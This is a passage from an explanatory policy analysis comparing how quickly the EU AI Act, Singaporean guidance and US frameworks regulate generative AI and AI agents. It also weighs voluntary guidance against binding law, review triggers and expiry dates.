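| 21 April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
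| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models apply |
| November 2025 | The Commission proposes postponing the high-risk duties |
| 27 July 2026 | The postponement enters into force |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other duties apply, including marking AI-generated content from new systems |
| 2 December 2026 | Older systems must also mark their content, and two new prohibitions apply |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems apply |
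| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems inside regulated products apply |

High-risk systems are the ones that could do the most harm, such as software that screens job applicants. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect six days before that deadline, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. It gave companies sixteen more months to comply, so those that had not prepared for August lost nothing by waiting.

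The EU postponed the duties so that companies would first have technical standards and guidelines, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. That is sensible, because a duty to make a system accurate is hard to meet without a standard for measuring accuracy. But Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes were mostly cosmetic and only gave Brussels more time. Raposo thinks the main problem is that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, which a later date does not fix.

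Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models can also rely on a voluntary code of practice to show that they meet their duties. The Act called for the code by 2 May 2025, but the Commission published it on 10 July, 23 days before the duties applied. The late drafting also delayed part of the Act's practical effect.

The EU took about eight months to turn the proposed amendment into published law, while MAS took almost eleven to turn draft guidelines into final ones. Most of the amendment's practical effect came from moving dates, which is easier than writing new duties. Loosening rules seems to be quicker than tightening them, as with the American rules on genetic engineering.

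### How the Act treats agents

The Act regulates AI systems by the risks of their use and general-purpose models by their capabilities. Agents have no category of their own. An agent counts as high-risk if it does a job the Act lists, regardless of its autonomy.

Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists employment, education and access to essential services among the fields for stand-alone high-risk systems. Assessing an individual's creditworthiness falls under essential services. If the baker trades as an individual, the bank's lending agent would probably be high-risk, and from December 2027 its developer would have to build in automatic record-keeping and human oversight. If the bakery is a company, the same agent would probably not be high-risk, even if it assessed the same accounts. The agent that pays the bank's suppliers falls outside the category because paying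 invoices isn't a listed use.

For high-risk systems, however, the Act covers misuse that results from interaction with other AI systems, a risk that the Singaporean and American texts cover only in part. As Blycha and colleagues note, developers must assess risks from "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The Act's definition of that phrase includes misuse of this kind. A developer of a high-risk lending agent would therefore have to consider how the agent might behave with another company's agent.

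Because the Act classifies AI by use, it is less likely to become outdated when a new kind of AI appears. A lending decision, for example, falls in the same category whatever kind of AI makes it. But the strictest duties don't apply to an agent that moves money in a field the Act doesn't list.

### Dates of issue and dates of effect

Months in the table run from ChatGPT's release for generative AI and from Auto-GPT's release in March 2023 for agents. The AI Act's date of issue is July 2024, when it was published.

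| Text | Issued | Takes effect | What backs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Generative AI** | | | |
| Singapore's generative framework | 18 months | No date set | Nothing specific |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | 19 months | 32 months | Fines, from 44 months |
| NIST's profile, United States | 20 months | No date set | Nothing specific |
| **Agents** | | | |
| AI Act, stand-alone high-risk uses | 15 months | 56 months | Fines |
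| Singapore's agent framework | 34 months | No date set | Nothing specific |
| MAS's guidelines, Singapore | 42 months | 54 months for oversight, 66 for controls | Supervision |
| OCC's framework, United States | 43 months | No date set, since it creates no expectations | Examiners' questions |

For generative AI, the three texts came out within two months of one another. For agents, the EU's 15 months is the shortest time, but it reflects luck and broad drafting more than a response, because the EU proposed its law before agents existed in this form. Counting from August 2025, when few office workers used agents, would subtract about 29 months from every figure for agents without changing their order.

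Even after the postponement, the Act's high-risk duties will apply to some lending agents ten months before MAS expects Singaporean banks to have full controls over their own lending agents. However, MAS's guidelines cover every use of AI in finance, while the Act applies to particular uses. The EU could also postpone the high-risk duties again.

### A quick text against a slow one

The date a rule takes effect doesn't show how many firms change their practices on that date. Suppose a voluntary text and a law ask for the same safeguard and, as with generative AI, firms can follow the voluntary text from month 18 while the law applies from month 32. If 50% of firms follow the voluntary text and 90% obey the law, the voluntary text provides more total months of protection per firm until month 49 or 50, after which the law provides more.

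The answer depends heavily on compliance. If only 20% follow the voluntary text, the law overtakes it in month 36. If 80% do, the law doesn't catch up until month 144, twelve years after the technology appeared. (These percentages are illustrative, and the 53% average for the White House commitments isn't a substitute, because it measures published evidence from 16 unusually prominent companies.)

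Averages also hide which firms don't comply. Marchant complained that only responsible companies follow soft law, and the others may cause most of the harm. A law with fines can reach them. For general-purpose models, the Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But a fine works only if a regulator finds the breach, and a binding rule can weaken when there are too few inspectors to enforce it, as has happened with American wage law.

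A government can publish guidance first and legislate later, although the calculation treats the two as alternatives. That sequence gives firms something to follow until the law is in place. But it can also remove the pressure to legislate, as the derivatives dealers' reporting framework did in the 1990s. A government that wants the benefits of both therefore needs a way to move from guidance to legislation.

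### Turning guidance into duties

Liu argues that the American government has attached binding requirements to voluntary guidance before. NIST published a voluntary cybersecurity framework in 2014, following an executive order. In 2016, officials reorganised the annual audits of federal agencies around it. In 2017, a second order required agencies to report within 90 days on how they were implementing the framework, and agencies that did badly risked losing funding for computer systems. Companies that sold to the government also began to use the framework.

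The Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights of 2012 also began as voluntary principles. The Obama administration drafted a bill in 2015 to make them enforceable, but industry called it excessive, consumer groups said it was full of loopholes, and nobody in Congress sponsored it. Liu argues that this happened because the government could control its own agencies' budgets but had no such hold over companies that collect personal data.

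This resembles what made the genetic engineering guidelines effective. It suits AI because AI companies want government contracts for their reputational value as well as the revenue. But two cases are weak evidence for a general rule, and the cybersecurity route took four years. The cybersecurity framework is also still voluntary for most private infrastructure, and a president can cancel an executive order unilaterally.

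Ohio, Utah and some other states have given the same framework legal weight by offering companies that follow a recognised standard a defence against lawsuits over data breaches. This rewards compliance without requiring it, but a company could follow outdated guidance and keep the defence. By contrast, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that liability for severe harms, with no blanket exemption, would give other obligations consequences. The institute was assessing one AI developer's proposal, which states this principle but does not turn it into a workable legal standard.

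### A statutory duty with guidance inside it

Another design puts a short duty in law and leaves the details to texts that regulators can change. Representative Lori Trahan, quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, wants the largest companies to publish and follow safety frameworks and submit to outside audits, and wants regulators to be able to enforce and update these requirements. This resembles Reuel and Undheim's proposal for mandatory minimum standards that improve as knowledge grows. The order requiring carmakers to report crashes worked similarly, because the regulator could rewrite it within weeks under an existing law.

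Reuel and Undheim concede that adaptive rules can lead to insufficient oversight, uncertainty for companies and regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of its regulator. Capture seems the most serious, because companies hold most of the expertise. The EU's experience also shows that when a duty depends on guidance, late guidance can delay the duty, and companies that help to write the standards might benefit from finishing late. A legislature could reduce this risk by writing a simple fallback duty into the law, such as keeping records of an agent's actions, which would apply on the original date even if the standards were not ready.

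It also has to decide who checks compliance. The accord relies on auditors that companies hire. The institute suggests that, because there are roughly five leading developers, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than building a private market for assessors. That seems right for the largest models, provided the government can recruit the staff, but it wouldn't work for the thousands of firms that use agents.

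### Reviews, triggers and expiry dates

The currency code's three-year review shows that a fixed date can make authors revisit a text. But AI agents improved so much in 2026 that three years would be too long between reviews of AI guidance. A capability trigger would instead start a review when AI passes a chosen threshold.

Reuel and Undheim suggested criteria of this kind for the AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it. A better training method could produce an equally capable model with less computation, and developers could split a model into several that each stay below the threshold. Article 51 lets the Commission amend the threshold, so their criticism that the Act has no way to revise it goes too far. But no particular event triggers that power, so the Commission has to notice the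 problem itself.

A trigger for reviewing agent guidance could use the rate at which agents complete long tasks unaided. OpenAI's figure for tasks of two to four hours doubled between March and October 2026. If Singapore had promised to review its agent framework whenever that rate doubled, a review would have been due within a year of publication. Companies might then choose easier tasks or stop publishing the figure, so an independent body would have to measure the rate. A trigger based on reported incidents would be harder to manipulate if reporting were compulsory, but it would prompt a review only after someone had been harmed.

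Expiry dates force officials to decide, because a rule lapses if they do nothing. This suits exclusions, such as the American bank regulators' exclusion of generative and agentic AI, because the gap in coverage closes if officials don't act. It suits protections badly, since a useful duty can disappear through neglect, as the American crash reporting order risked doing in April 2026. The 2023 White House commitments had a better end point for a voluntary text, because the companies said they intended to follow them until regulations on the same issues came into force.

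### Rules that software applies

Blycha and colleagues think any of these designs will be too slow if people apply the rules only after an agent has acted. They propose registering each agent and linking it to a legally responsible person. Software would then check each action against the relevant contract and law before the agent could carry it out. The bank could then tell whose agent was requesting a payment and whether it had permission.

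The proposal by Blycha and colleagues would be much less useful for deciding whether refusing a loan was fair, because lawyers argue about that even when they have all the facts. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge problems with drafting and with people who stay outside the system, and they list testing the proposal in practice as an open question. It also needs governments to create a registry, so it doesn't avoid the delay of legislation.

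In the United States, most of the binding designs depend on Congress. Liu's example is the AI Civil Rights Act, which would require risk reviews before companies deploy AI in areas such as employment and housing. Senator Ed Markey introduced it in 2024 and again in December 2025, but by September 2026 it had not reached a floor vote. Agencies can adopt review dates, triggers and purchasing conditions without Congress, so those parts are the most likely to arrive soon.
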